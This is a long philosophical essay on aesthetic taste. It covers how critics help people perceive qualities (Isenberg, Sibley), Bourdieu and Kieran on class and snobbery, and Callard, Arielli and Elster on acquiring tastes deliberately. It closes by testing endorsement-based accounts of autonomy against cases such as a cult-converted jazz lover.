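In *Critical Communication* (1949), Arnold Isenberg denied that critics have general rules that link their reasons to their verdicts. On the view he rejected, criticism is a kind of proof, in which a critic gives a verdict (the painting is good), a reason (it has a wavelike contour) and, at least implicitly, a general rule (a wavelike contour makes a painting better). But anyone can draw a wavy line on a blackboard, and the drawing will be no better for it. The critic's remark must therefore do something other than support a conclusion.

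Isenberg's example is the art historian Ludwig Goldscheider's description of El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz*, in which the outline of the figures in the foreground rises and falls like a wave. On Isenberg's account, as *Aesthetic Communication* (Page, 2025) explains it, the phrase "wavelike contour" narrows the viewers' search by ruling out colours, masses and straight lines. They then follow the row of figures until they see the particular curve that Goldscheider saw. No words could have conveyed exactly that curve, but viewers who find it share the critic's perception, which Isenberg calls "sameness of vision". They can then rely on the painting itself as evidence instead of Goldscheider's word.

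Frank Sibley, in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), explained why criticism has to work in this way. Applying words such as "graceful", "delicate" and "garish" requires taste. According to *Aesthetic Appraisal*, a later discussion of his work, non-aesthetic features can support such descriptions but cannot define them. A vase may be delicate because of its pale colour and thin curves, but nobody could deduce this from a list of its colours and measurements, because another pale, thin vase might be insipid. A critic therefore tries various ways of getting people to see the quality. She may point to a line or a patch of colour, simply say that the drawing is nervous, use a metaphor, or ask how the picture would look if the yellow were lighter. She may repeat herself, and Sibley allows that a gesture sometimes achieves more than talking. If the listener still doesn't see the quality, the critic can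 try something else, but she has no argument that obliges the listener to agree.

Page works through a longer example, the art historian T. J. Clark's account of Nicolas Poussin's *Landscape with a Man Killed by a Snake* (1648). It goes roughly as follows:

1. Clark gives the quality a name. He says that the painting is balanced and that its balance centres on a woman on a path, whose figure has a "beckoning lightness". Readers who have never seen the painting learn little from this, because thousands of paintings are balanced.
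2. He says what he thinks the painting is about. It asks how much death and terror nature can contain and still be something that people value. Readers now know to look for a balance of light and dark in the subject as well as in the paint.
3. The reader looks at the details. In the dark bottom left corner, a snake is devouring a dead man. A running man cannot take his eyes off it. The woman, lit from the top left, stretches out an arm towards the runner.
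4. The reader either sees the runner as suspended between the dark corner and the lit woman, with her gesture holding the picture in balance, or does not see it.
5. Readers who do see it can explain Clark's remark in their own words, which Page treats as evidence that they have understood it.

Page thinks Isenberg's account leaves out the second step. Isenberg treats the critic's words mainly as directions for looking, but no set of directions would convey this particular balance to someone who had no idea what the painting was about. Page also thinks Clark does put the quality into words, although readers will usually misunderstand them unless they have seen the painting. If Page is right, learning to perceive a work includes learning to interpret it, and an interpretation is harder to check than a contour. A viewer can trace El Greco's wave with a finger but can't so easily tell whether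 the woman really beckons or Clark's word has made her seem to.

Advertisers use some of Sibley's methods too. They sell lipstick and steak sauce with metaphor and repetition, so we can't tell criticism from manipulation by technique alone. But a critic who calls a line nervous gives people something to look for in the drawing, and they may look and disagree. Saying that a lipstick comes from "east of the sun" attaches a pleasant feeling to it without helping anyone notice anything about it.

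The claim that liking follows perception also needs qualification. In *Aesthetic Taste*, Martínez Marín and Schellekens discuss a scene in Proust in which Bergotte, a novelist, reads a critic's article and goes to look again at Vermeer's *View of Delft*, one of his favourite paintings. The article leads him to notice for the first time small figures in blue, the pink of the sand and a tiny patch of yellow wall. The patch seems precious to him, and he decides that his own recent books are too dry. Some philosophers say that taste begins with perceiving qualities, and others that it begins with feeling. Martínez Marín and Schellekens think neither account is enough and propose a process they call attunement, in which people gradually adjust their sensitivity to what they perceive in a work. On that account, a friend's enthusiasm may reasonably come first and lead a person to pay attention,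 provided that the person's liking can then grow, change or disappear in response to what they find.

### Why a contented listener should care

Suppose that true judges exist and that they love late Beethoven. Jerrold Levinson, in *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), asks why this should matter to people who aren't true judges and are happy with the music they already like. They would have to spend years learning to enjoy what the judges enjoy, and they might stop enjoying some of what they like now.

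Levinson's answer starts with works that have kept rewarding people across many periods and cultures. Their survival suggests that they are unusually able to reward attention. People who can appreciate those works fully, and who also know more ordinary pleasures, are in a good position to compare the two. Their preference for one experience over another is evidence that the preferred one is more rewarding, much as Mill argued. Contented listeners therefore have some reason to think they are missing something.

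Hume is too optimistic about delicate taste. He admits that a very delicate palate can be a nuisance to its owner and his friends, but says that a delicate taste in wit or beauty is always desirable because it is the source of the finest and most innocent enjoyments. A good ear can also be a nuisance, for instance to a trained singer at an amateur concert and to whoever is sitting beside them.

Page instead assumes that great works demand discernment from us. People who enjoy *Hamlet* merely as another play with a sad ending feel that they have fallen short, and Page regards that feeling as evidence of the demand. But people who are content with ordinary pleasures may never have the feeling, and they are the people Levinson's question is about.

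Levinson's own answer is the best of the three. It gives a contented listener a reason to try late Beethoven, much as a well-travelled friend's advice gives someone a reason to visit Lisbon. But the listener can weigh that reason against the years of effort required and reasonably decline. The argument does not entitle a teacher, or anyone else, to change the taste of a person who has declined.

### Bourdieu on class and Kieran on snobbery

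The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu doubted educated people's belief that their taste is neutral discernment. In *Distinction* (1979), he drew on surveys of more than 1,200 French people in the 1960s. Bach's *The Well-Tempered Clavier* was most popular among university teachers and artists, and *The Blue Danube* among manual workers. Educated people were also more willing to say that cabbages or the bark of a tree could make a beautiful photograph, and less impressed by sunsets. Bourdieu concluded that taste marks a person's place in society. In his account, children of educated parents acquire the approved preferences at home, schools reward them for it, and everybody mistakes the result for natural sensitivity.

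A link between taste and class does not show that there is nothing to perceive. Knowledge of Latin was also linked to class in 1960s France, yet Latin sentences have meanings. Bourdieu himself said that a work of art has meaning only for someone who has learned the code for deciphering it, which suggests that trained viewers do find something there. His stronger point is that only some codes earn prestige. For example, schools give no prizes for identifying a fault by listening to an engine, though a mechanic who can do this has a delicate ear in Hume's sense.

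Some evidence fits both Bourdieu and his opponents. In *How to Distinguish and Reconcile Sensitive and Conceptual Taste*, Clewis reports a study by psychologists in Vienna in which artists and art historians tended to find simple, asymmetrical shapes beautiful, while people without training preferred complex, symmetrical ones. Clewis suggests that the experts judged with concepts from their training, such as genres and art-historical styles, while the others used a more basic sensitivity that all humans share. He considers both kinds of judgement valid. Bourdieu might say instead that the experts had learned to look down on easy pleasures. People without training can presumably see whether a shape is symmetrical, so the study shows that education goes with different preferences, but not that it improves perception. Clewis's discussion of John Cage's *4'33"* raises a similar doubt. The performers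 play nothing, so knowing the history of music may help a listener understand why the piece matters, but it can't help them hear more notes.

Training in one tradition may also count for little in another. In *The Geography of Taste*, Lopes, Matherne and colleagues imagine an accomplished musician who attends a concert in a country she doesn't know and loves it. The next day, local people tell her that the performance boldly challenged tradition, that one singer lacked proper training and that the players were showing off. She noticed none of this. A slow piece that made them think of dawn had struck her only as strange and calm. Lopes and colleagues argue that even if she learned this music thoroughly, she would not gain a single expertise that let her judge both traditions side by side. Their argument supports the idea that practice reveals more in a work, but it counts against Hume's hope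 for one standard. Hume wrote that only a "peasant or Indian" would greatly admire the crudest painting, but he seems not to have considered that he might himself be untrained in another tradition.

The philosopher Matthew Kieran describes how snobbery can affect even people with excellent training. In *The Vice of Snobbery* (2010), he characterizes snobs as people whose judgements respond to social features irrelevant to a work's quality, such as who else admires it, because they want to be or feel superior. Snobs may know a great deal and sincerely enjoy what they praise. They will often be right, too, since prestigious works are often good. This makes snobbery hard to detect, even for snobs themselves, and Kieran thinks it threatens everyone's confidence in their own judgements. His remedy is to cultivate better motives, so that people attend to a work for what is good in it.

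Hume could reply that snobbery is a prejudice and that his true judges have none. This is true by definition but doesn't help anyone find such judges. A more practical reply is that snobs and true judges behave differently when someone changes a work's status but not the work itself. If a critic's praise for the same wine changes with the label on the bottle, the critic was responding to the label.

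### Which claims an experiment can test

If trained tasters have learned to perceive more, they should do better than other people at picking the odd one out of three unlabeled glasses of wine, two of them filled from the same bottle. An experimenter can also test beginners repeatedly during a course to see whether their likings change only after they get better at telling wines apart. A course that changed what people liked without improving that ability would be hard to defend as an education of the senses.

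But tests of this kind have the same limit as the key in the cask. The key proved that the wine contained iron, not that the iron was a flaw, and some drinkers might enjoy a trace of it. An experimenter can count how many people like the taste, but if a teacher has shaped their liking, the count includes the teacher's influence. An experiment also can't settle whether a finer pleasure is worth several years of study and the loss of a simpler one.

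Even a perfect score would not show that the training was legitimate. Suppose Elsa's cult had used the same drugs and coercion to drill its recruits until they could write down any solo after one hearing. Elsa would then perceive more in jazz than Daniel does, and her love of it might rest entirely on what she heard. Most people would still say that the cult had wronged her, since she, unlike Daniel, never set out to learn any of it.

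## Acquiring a taste on purpose

An acquired taste is a liking for something that a person at first found unpleasant or dull. Some people set out to acquire one. They keep ordering olives after disliking the first one, or buy a season ticket to the opera in the hope of coming to enjoy it. They seem to be in a much better position than Elsa, because they change their own taste and it is hard to see whom they could have wronged. But it is also hard to say what reason they have to work towards a taste whose value they can't yet appreciate, and some of them may only persuade themselves that they like the thing.

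### Callard's music student

The philosopher Agnes Callard has a theory of how people come to care about something new. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she distinguishes valuing a thing from merely believing that it is valuable. She believes that opera is valuable, but people who know her would be baffled if she went to Germany to hear one. Someone who values opera also responds to it emotionally, sees it as a reason to do things such as travel, and thinks these reactions are justified.

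People often change themselves to serve values they already have. Callard was a vegetarian when she visited relatives in Hungary, where every dish seemed to contain meat. She decided that a good guest would eat the food and enjoy it, so she tried to learn to like meat. She calls this kind of change self-cultivation. She already valued hospitality and could see exactly what she would gain.

She uses "aspiration" to mean trying to acquire a value that one doesn't yet have. Her example is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect music to relax him or to impress anyone, and these efforts take time and money away from his other projects. If he said he was doing it for the intrinsic value of music, this would sound hollow, because he doesn't appreciate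 that value yet.

If Bill already appreciated music, he wouldn't need the class, but if he doesn't, the value of music seems to give him no reason to attend. Callard answers that he acts on a proleptic reason, one based on a value that a person grasps only partly and hopes to grasp fully. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) adds that such a person knows their appreciation is defective and feels a need to improve it.

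*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson, 2024), a hostile essay on Callard's book *Aspiration*, describes how this works for Callard's music student. The student's reason has two sides. One is something she already wants, such as a good grade or the chocolate she has promised herself for listening to the end. The other is the value of music, which will be reason enough once she can appreciate it. In the meantime, she arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she won't go to a film instead, and she pinches herself to stay awake. A student who wanted only the grade might do the same, but the aspirant would give up the chocolate if it stopped helping her to appreciate music, and she hopes eventually to do without it.

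Other philosophers have doubted that such a change can be rational. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that a person deciding whether to have a child, for example, has to choose between two sets of core preferences, and that any verdict arbitrarily favours one of them. L. A. Paul suggested that the person might have a higher-order preference for acquiring new preferences. Callard objects that such a preference would be an equally good reason to have a child or to emigrate, so it can't explain why someone chose one over the other.

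Callard answers that the change is gradual. Thomason explains in a review of *Aspiration* that people imagine having children and spend time with other people's before they decide to become parents, so the decision comes partway through a longer process. Bill, too, can learn a little from each concert about what music offers, which gives him a slightly better reason to attend the next. Callard thinks Bill acts rationally throughout because he responds to what he takes to be a reason, even though he can't yet state it properly.

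Wolfson denies that this requires a special kind of reason. In his version, the student has seen people she respects absorbed in a performance and suspects that they are getting something she isn't, or perhaps a piece baffled and intrigued her. "I want to find out what they hear" is an ordinary reason, and she can already state it in full. He also complains that Callard's student seems to take no pleasure in music and to care mainly about her own shortcomings, so she might as well have taken up stamp collecting.

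Wolfson is probably right that curiosity and some early enjoyment are enough to keep most people who take such classes going. But Callard points out that people can be curious only about what they already suspect is there to learn, and a good course raises questions that a student couldn't have thought of at the start. On both accounts the student acts on an inkling that may be mistaken. Callard accepts this and says aspirants know they may be "left empty-handed".

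### Persuading oneself

The philosopher Kevin Melchionne is more suspicious of acquiring tastes on purpose. He distinguishes acquired tastes from ordinary or discovered ones, which people simply find they have. He classes acquired taste as a form of intentional belief acquisition (getting oneself to believe something on purpose) or adaptive preference formation (adjusting one's preferences to one's circumstances). Either can involve self-deception. For example, a man who badly wants to be an opera lover has a motive to remember a dull evening as a pleasant one. Melchionne thinks acquired tastes have a place in the development of a person's taste, but he warns that relying on them too heavily can distort it.

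*Notes on the Self-Manipulation of Taste* (Arielli, 2016) gives some unflattering examples. An ambitious employee develops a passion for tennis after noticing that his boss plays. In Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, Lucy Steele transfers her affections from Edward to his brother Robert once Edward has lost his inheritance, and persuades herself that money has nothing to do with it. Arielli also imagines an admirer of modern art in Nazi Germany, where the regime condemned such art as degenerate. She pretends to despise it, and the strain of pretending eventually leads her to change her taste.

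Callard wouldn't count any of these people as aspirants, because they want promotion, money or safety rather than a new value for its own sake. But people don't always know which kind of change they are making. A listener who wants to seem cultured and one who wants to hear more in Bartók may buy the same tickets, and both may sincerely say they are there for the music.

### The fox and the character planner

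The philosopher Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preference", and his main example in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and so decides they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he no longer wants them. Elster replies that the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his preference is a poor reason to leave him without any.

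Elster contrasts the fox with people who practise character planning, which means recognizing the limits on one's options and deliberately shaping one's wants to fit. Someone who can't afford to travel might cultivate an interest in local birds. Elster thinks that this can be good for a person's autonomy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees but argues that Elster never manages to say what the difference is. Colburn finds three suggestions in Elster's work and rejects all of them:

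- **The fox's change is purely causal, while the planner's is a conscious strategy.** But conscious strategies have causes too.
- **The fox's change is unconscious.** But so is the formation of most preferences, including the desire for food when one is hungry, and nobody thinks that hunger undermines autonomy.
- **Drives shape the fox's preference, while higher-order preferences shape the planner's.** But consider the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of an oppressed wife who believes that she should have only obedient desires. She unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. A higher-order preference has shaped her desires, but she is hardly a model of autonomy.

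Colburn answers that the fox is subject to covert influence, which means he is necessarily unaware of what explains his preference. If the fox realized that he called the grapes sour only because they were out of reach, he could hardly go on believing it. The birdwatcher, by contrast, can say "I took this up because I couldn't afford to travel" and still enjoy the birds. Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, suggests testing instead whether the person ends up with coherent preferences, as happens in character planning but not in sour grapes. The fox presumably still likes ripe grapes, and he has no good reason to think these are unripe.

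By these standards, Bill is much closer to the birdwatcher than to the fox. He changes his taste deliberately and comes to value something within his reach more highly, while the fox lowers his opinion of something he can't reach. Bill also isn't adapting to a limit, since he could have carried on without music. Melchionne's comparison with adaptive preferences therefore doesn't fit him well.

But it does fit some people who begin as Bill did. Suppose a woman starts going to the opera because her colleagues admire people who like it. If she can admit this and still enjoy the singing, her taste doesn't depend on covert influence. If admitting her motive would end her enjoyment, she is in the fox's position, even though she planned to acquire the taste.

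Openness with oneself isn't always enough either. Zimmerman's *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003) describes people who intentionally resign themselves to oppression. Zimmerman thinks that resigning themselves can compromise their autonomy, even though they may know exactly what they are doing. If a tyrant bans music and a violinist trains herself not to miss it, the tyrant isn't excused because she trained herself.

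### Arielli's doubts about a true self

Another objection to changing our tastes on purpose is that they make us who we are, so changing them deliberately is a betrayal of ourselves. Arielli compares this worry to the fate of Alex in *A Clockwork Orange*, whose conditioning makes him reject both the violence and the Beethoven he loves.

Arielli replies that there is probably no "true self" with fixed tastes to betray. Upbringing, biology, the media and other people all shape what a person likes, mostly without the person noticing. He also cites a survey of about 20,000 people by the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach and Daniel Gilbert, in which most respondents said their tastes had changed but expected their present tastes to last. The survey is good evidence that people underestimate how much their tastes will change. It is weaker evidence against a true self, since someone's taste in music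 might change several times while something more basic about them stayed the same.

Arielli proposes asking whether a person has reflected on a taste, rather than whether the taste is authentic. In his view, autonomous people try to recognize what has shaped their preferences and push those influences in new directions. His example from art is Marcel Duchamp, who said he had forced himself to contradict himself to avoid conforming to his own taste.

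Arielli lists several ways to acquire a taste on purpose. People can act as if they already liked something, expose themselves to it repeatedly, or spend time with others who like it. They can also compare it with things they already enjoy, or pay attention only to its good points. He admits that these methods come close to self-deception, but thinks that knowing how to deceive oneself can be a tool of autonomy.

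Some methods of acquiring a taste deserve less trust than others. Comparing a difficult quartet with a familiar song may help a listener hear how the quartet is built. But paying attention only to the good points would work just as well on a bad quartet, and the listener would have no way to find out that it was bad.

Reflection is also a low standard. The employee who takes up tennis to please his boss may have reflected carefully on his tastes. In *Acquired Taste*, Arielli (2018) distinguishes intrinsic motives for acquiring a taste, such as a sincere wish to appreciate something unfamiliar, from extrinsic ones, such as a wish for status. Critics say that tastes acquired for extrinsic motives are unstable, and the employee may well lose interest in tennis when his boss retires. Arielli thinks the pleasure may still be real. This is plausible, but it means that real pleasure doesn't show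 that someone acquired a taste for good reasons.

If Arielli is right, we also can't complain that the cult replaced Elsa's true self with a false one, but we can still complain that the cult, rather than Elsa, directed how she changed.

### When someone else supplies the inkling

People seldom get the idea for a new taste entirely by themselves. Daniel had a friend who loved jazz, and Callard says that aspirants look for mentors because they can't manage alone. A teacher may tell a student that a difficult work is worth the effort, and a seller may tell a customer the same about an expensive whisky. The student and the customer both have to take this partly on trust, since they can't yet appreciate what they're being offered.

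Callard contrasts teaching with selling. Her ideal consumer knows what she wants before she enters the shop, whereas a college teacher helps students "learn to want something". But Galbraith complained that sellers also teach people to want things, and Callard admits in a footnote that her picture of the consumer is "cartoonishly simple". Payment doesn't distinguish teaching from selling either, because piano teachers charge by the hour.

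A more useful test is whether the learner can find the promised value for herself, as viewers can check a drawing for the nervous line that a critic points out. A whisky merchant can make the same kind of promise by telling a customer that he will learn to taste fruit behind the smoke. But if the merchant says only that discerning people drink this whisky, he gives the customer nothing to look for in the glass. A teacher who recommends Beethoven only because discerning people listen to him gives the student nothing to listen for either.

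Even an honest search for a work's virtues can go wrong. Sherri Irvin argued in a 2007 paper that forgeries corrupt people's aesthetic understanding. People who want to refine their taste must at first defer to others about which works deserve their attention, and a forger exploits that deference. Suppose a student learns to recognize Vermeer's style from a group of paintings that includes a fake. She will look for Vermeer's virtues in the fake and may then mistake its faults for marks of his style, which would make her a worse judge of his work. Learners therefore need to test what they find against works that their teacher or seller did not select.

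The learner must also be free to conclude that the value isn't there, at least for her. Wolfson describes a student who gives music a good try, decides it isn't for her, and drops the class. He thinks she may still have been an aspirant. Callard's own education allowed for this. She switched from physics to classics as an undergraduate and didn't feel that she had broken off her studies. In her account, professors offer guidance to students who choose to devote themselves to a subject, and a student who loses interest can devote herself to another.

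By contrast, a course leader might treat every doubt as proof that the pupil needs more lessons. Nothing the pupil experiences could then count against the promise. Sellers who earn more the longer people stay have an obvious motive to run a course this way, but a teacher who enjoys having disciples might do it even without pay.

It can be hard to tell cultivating a taste from manipulating it, because difficult works do take time. A teacher who says "give it another month" may be right, and a student who leaves after a week has learned little about whether the work is any good. The teacher can help by saying roughly what the student should begin to notice, and when, so that the student has some reason to stop if she doesn't.

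The student's liking for the music is not enough to confirm the promise. Arielli's *A Taste for Habits* points out that familiarity often increases appreciation, so she might have come to like almost anything after a month of listening. She has better evidence if she can say what she now hears that she missed before, though that leaves open whether her later self can vouch for the change. Finley's case is less clear because the platform showed the jazz videos without promising anything, so Finley had no claim to check and no obvious point at which to decide that jazz had fallen short.

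## Reflective endorsement as the test

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval, after consideration, of a preference or of how they acquired it. Many philosophers give this approval great weight. Under the reflective endorsement test, a change of taste is legitimate if the person who went through it endorses it. For example, if a student has come to love a difficult quartet, the change is legitimate if she is glad of it on reflection.

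Philosophers disagree about what she has to approve of, and under what conditions. Four well-known accounts set different requirements:

- For Harry Frankfurt, she must want to have the taste and want it to move her to act.
- For Gerald Dworkin, she must identify with the taste, and nobody may have brought this about by means that make her identification alien to her.
- For John Christman, she must not feel alienated from the taste when she reflects on how she acquired it, in circumstances that allow her to reflect properly.
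- For Richard Brandt, the taste must survive when she repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the relevant facts.

Frankfurt was explaining free will, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that other philosophers have treated his account as a model of autonomy. Dworkin and Christman were writing about autonomy, and Brandt about what makes a desire rational. We can still apply all four accounts to Elsa, whom a cult drugged and coerced into loving jazz, and to Daniel, who trained himself to love it.

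### Frankfurt's willing addict

Frankfurt presented his account in a 1971 essay, which Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982) reprints. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to move one to act.

Frankfurt describes three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it began to fade. Frankfurt says the willing addict's will isn't free, since he would take the drug even if he wanted not to crave it. But he takes it "freely and of his own free will", because he has made the desire his own.

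Daniel now loves jazz and wants that love to motivate him to go to concerts, so he meets Frankfurt's requirement. Elsa meets it too, because she loves jazz and wants to love it. If the feeling faded, she would go back to the cult to have it restored, which makes her like Frankfurt's willing addict.

Frankfurt considered something close to Elsa's case in a footnote. He says that if another person deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both may be fully responsible for his taking the drug, just as two people who press separate switches at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light going on. This is a reasonable answer about responsibility, and Elsa may well be answerable for what she spends on records. But it doesn't settle whether the cult treated her acceptably, and Frankfurt didn't claim that it did. Gary Watson, who edited the anthology, asks whether the citizens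 of *Brave New World* might also have the second-order volitions that Frankfurt describes. He concludes that brainwashing seems to need a different treatment from compulsive desire.

### The regress of approvals

If Elsa's love of jazz is her own because she approves of it, we can ask what makes the approval her own. She may approve of her approval, but the cult could have produced that as well, and the same question arises at each new level.

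Frankfurt noticed that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, but thought a person could end it by making a commitment. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work has decided that no further question remains, and his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson replied that second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so bringing them into an inner conflict just adds contenders. A person could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton addict is to his cravings. If a decisive commitment just means refusing to go up another level, Watson thinks the stopping point is arbitrary. If it means more than that, then the commitment gives the desire its special standing, and the hierarchy of desires is unnecessary.

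Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". This is more realistic, since few music lovers have opinions about their opinions of their tastes, but it is less useful for judging influence, because a successful cult removes both. Elsa may be more satisfied than Daniel, who sometimes wonders whether he should have spent those weeks learning Portuguese.

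Watson's own proposal separates what people desire from what they value. A person's values are the ends and principles that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make up a good and defensible life. He points out that people usually ask which action is most worth pursuing, and seldom which of their desires should move them. Values are a better place than desires to stop asking for further endorsement, because someone who judges that a thing is worth doing can usually give a reason for it. But a cult can teach values as well as desires, and Watson concedes that brainwashing is a problem for his theory as well as Frankfurt's.

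Requiring that all a person's preferences fit together may not end the regress, because the desire for consistency is itself a third-order preference, as Franklin and colleagues observe. Elsa's preferences may also fit together better than most people's, since the cult has rid her of any that conflicted with jazz.

### Approval with the right history

Another response is to examine how the approval came about. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, says that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and the process of identification satisfies "certain procedural constraints". Dworkin calls this second requirement procedural independence. Manipulation, deception and withholding relevant information can all violate it.

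Elsa now fails the test, because the cult produced her approval with drugs and coercion. Daniel passes, since he began by suspecting that there was something in the music and nobody tampered with his later judgement of it. Most people would want these verdicts. But anyone who wants to define manipulation by endorsement can't use Dworkin's account without arguing in a circle, because we have to know whether the cult manipulated Elsa before we can know whether her endorsement counts. It is easy to see that Elsa was manipulated, but people disagree about whether Finley was, who became obsessed with jazz after a recommender system kept showing videos about it.

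The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* accordingly says that a full account must specify which kinds of influence undermine critical reflection. Even a complete list might not be enough. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that some people satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions and still clearly lack autonomy. Dworkin later dropped the explicit requirement that people identify with their desires and emphasised the capacity to ask whether they do. It would be useful to check whether Elsa has this capacity. If she can't seriously consider whether she would be better off without jazz, we learn little from her saying that she is glad of it.

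Christman tried to make the person's own judgement take account of how a desire developed. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's 1991 conditions. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. The lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational.

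Elsa fails this version if she fought the cult at the time, or would have fought it had the drugs not clouded her mind. But the same condition counts against a boy whose parents make him practise the piano, because he pays close attention to what they are doing to him and resists it every afternoon.

Christman later changed his test to whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if they reflected now on how it arose. Alienation here means disowning the desire as well as disliking it. The boy, grown up and playing every evening, might laugh about the rows with his parents and feel no alienation. The newer test also deals well with people who have left cults. If Elsa escaped and was disgusted by the glow a saxophone still gave her, Christman could explain why the taste wasn't fully hers even though she still had it.

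The hard case is one where Elsa knows exactly what the cult did and doesn't mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accounts like Christman's set strict conditions on the circumstances in which a person reflects. If the cult has left Elsa unable to think critically about anything, she doesn't meet those conditions. But suppose she reasons perfectly well about her job, her friends and other people's religions. Then the main sign that her reflection is impaired is her approval, and we can treat that as proof only if we have already decided that she ought to disapprove.

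Freedom from alienation may also be too strict a test, because people can feel alienated from tastes that didn't come from manipulation. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that theories of endorsement have difficulty with what she calls authentic alienation, and that we need to distinguish two forms of endorsement that both contribute to autonomy. A music critic might be ashamed of loving sentimental ballads and wish she didn't, even though nobody manipulated her into loving them.

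### Brandt and the power of facts

Brandt wanted a test that didn't depend on anyone's values, including those of the person taking it. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains the procedure, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. The person tests a desire by "repeatedly representing" relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may add praise or blame, offer rewards, use their own prestige to influence the person or put the person into an artificial state such as relaxation. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational if it wouldn't.

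The procedure forbids much the same methods as the cult used, so it looks like a good antidote. Suppose Elsa spends her evenings, sober and alone, recalling what the cult did to her, what she has given up and how her old friends live. Her love of jazz might fade, but if it didn't, Brandt would have to call it rational. He accepted that some desires resist any amount of information because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and he counted these as rational. Sennett objects that, by this standard, the desire to drink would also be rational in an alcoholic who has lost his job and family and knows why. The test is a problem for our purposes because a cult does better on it by conditioning its members more thoroughly.

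Daniel might do worse than Elsa. If he repeatedly pictured the saliva that collects inside a trumpet, he might stop liking jazz, though the saliva is no reason to think less of the music. Brandt can't easily exclude this fact, because he counts information as relevant if being aware of it would affect the desire. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes the general objection that he confuses conditioning with deliberation. A fact can extinguish a desire through association alone, without giving the person any reason to abandon it.

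Sennett suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that the procedure doesn't affect. Many tastes in music probably belong there, since someone who knows everything about how a chord works may or may not like it. But if Daniel's and Elsa's tastes both fall into this category, the procedure hasn't distinguished between them.

Peter Railton's account of a person's good is similar but keeps a role for approval. As Loeb (1995) quotes it, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his situation with full and vivid information and no errors in reasoning. We could imagine a fully informed Elsa advising the Elsa who is about to attend her first meeting. The adviser would know about the drugs. She would also have to know what it is like to love jazz as the members do, and it is doubtful that anyone can know this without having been converted.

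### Paul's vampires

The philosopher L. A. Paul made this last difficulty famous in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience epistemically transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have had it, and personally transformative if it changes their core preferences. In her main thought experiment, a person has a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say that they love their new lives and would never go back, and that a mere human can't understand what being a vampire is like.

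Paul thinks the usual way of choosing rationally fails here. It requires people to consider how much they would value each outcome and how likely it is, but the person can't work out how much they would value life as a vampire because they don't know what it is like. They could rely on their friends' reports, but the friends now have vampires' preferences. Paul suggests the person could choose instead based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

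The vampires' reports resemble what Elsa would hear from the cult's members, who all say they are glad they joined. They may be sincere, but if the initiation makes everyone glad of it, a recruit who hears this learns that the initiation works and very little about whether to undergo it. Daniel got better evidence from his friend, who could point to things in the music and presumably disliked some jazz.

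Paul's argument is strongest for changes that are sudden, large and hard to reverse. Most changes in taste are not like this. Daniel could go to one concert and leave early, and Callard's music student acts on reasons that improve a little with each piece he hears. Paul's suggestion also doesn't protect people from bad influence, because a curious person might want very much to discover what life in a cult is like.

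### Asking before, after or both

The person before the change and the person after it may disagree, so anyone who relies on endorsement has to decide whom to ask. Suppose we describe the whole process to people beforehand, ask whether they approve, and ask again afterwards. Elsa went freely to her first meetings, but she would have refused the drugs and coercion if she had known about them. The table also includes the boy with the piano, a man who takes a wine course and later regrets that he can't enjoy cheap wine any more, and Elsa's daughter, who grows up inside the cult and looks forward to her own initiation.

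| Person | Approves before | Approves after |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Yes | Yes |
| Elsa | No | Yes |
| The boy whose parents make him practise | No | Yes |
| The wine student | Yes | No |
| Elsa's daughter | Yes | Yes |

If approval beforehand is what counts, this forbids the cult from converting Elsa, but it also forbids the boy's parents from making him practise. People often know too little beforehand to judge how they would be changed. The boy has no idea what it would be like to play well, and he may be judging the piano by his scales. A small child may have no view about the songs its parents are teaching it to love.

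A test based on approval afterwards would allow the parents to continue, but also the cult. This is the most serious objection to using endorsement as the test, because an influence that changes what people like can also change what they approve of, and anyone who wants to pass has a reason to change both. Asking afterwards also tends to leave out the people who disliked the process. If half of a piano class quits, nearly everyone still playing at the final concert will be glad of the lessons. The answer also depends on when people are asked. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which uses later endorsement as a formal constraint on AI systems, acknowledges this about its own measure.

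Requiring approval both before and after the change is the most cautious rule. It forbids Elsa's conversion, but also the boy's lessons and the wine course. It still allows the initiation of Elsa's daughter, because the cult had already shaped her earlier self.

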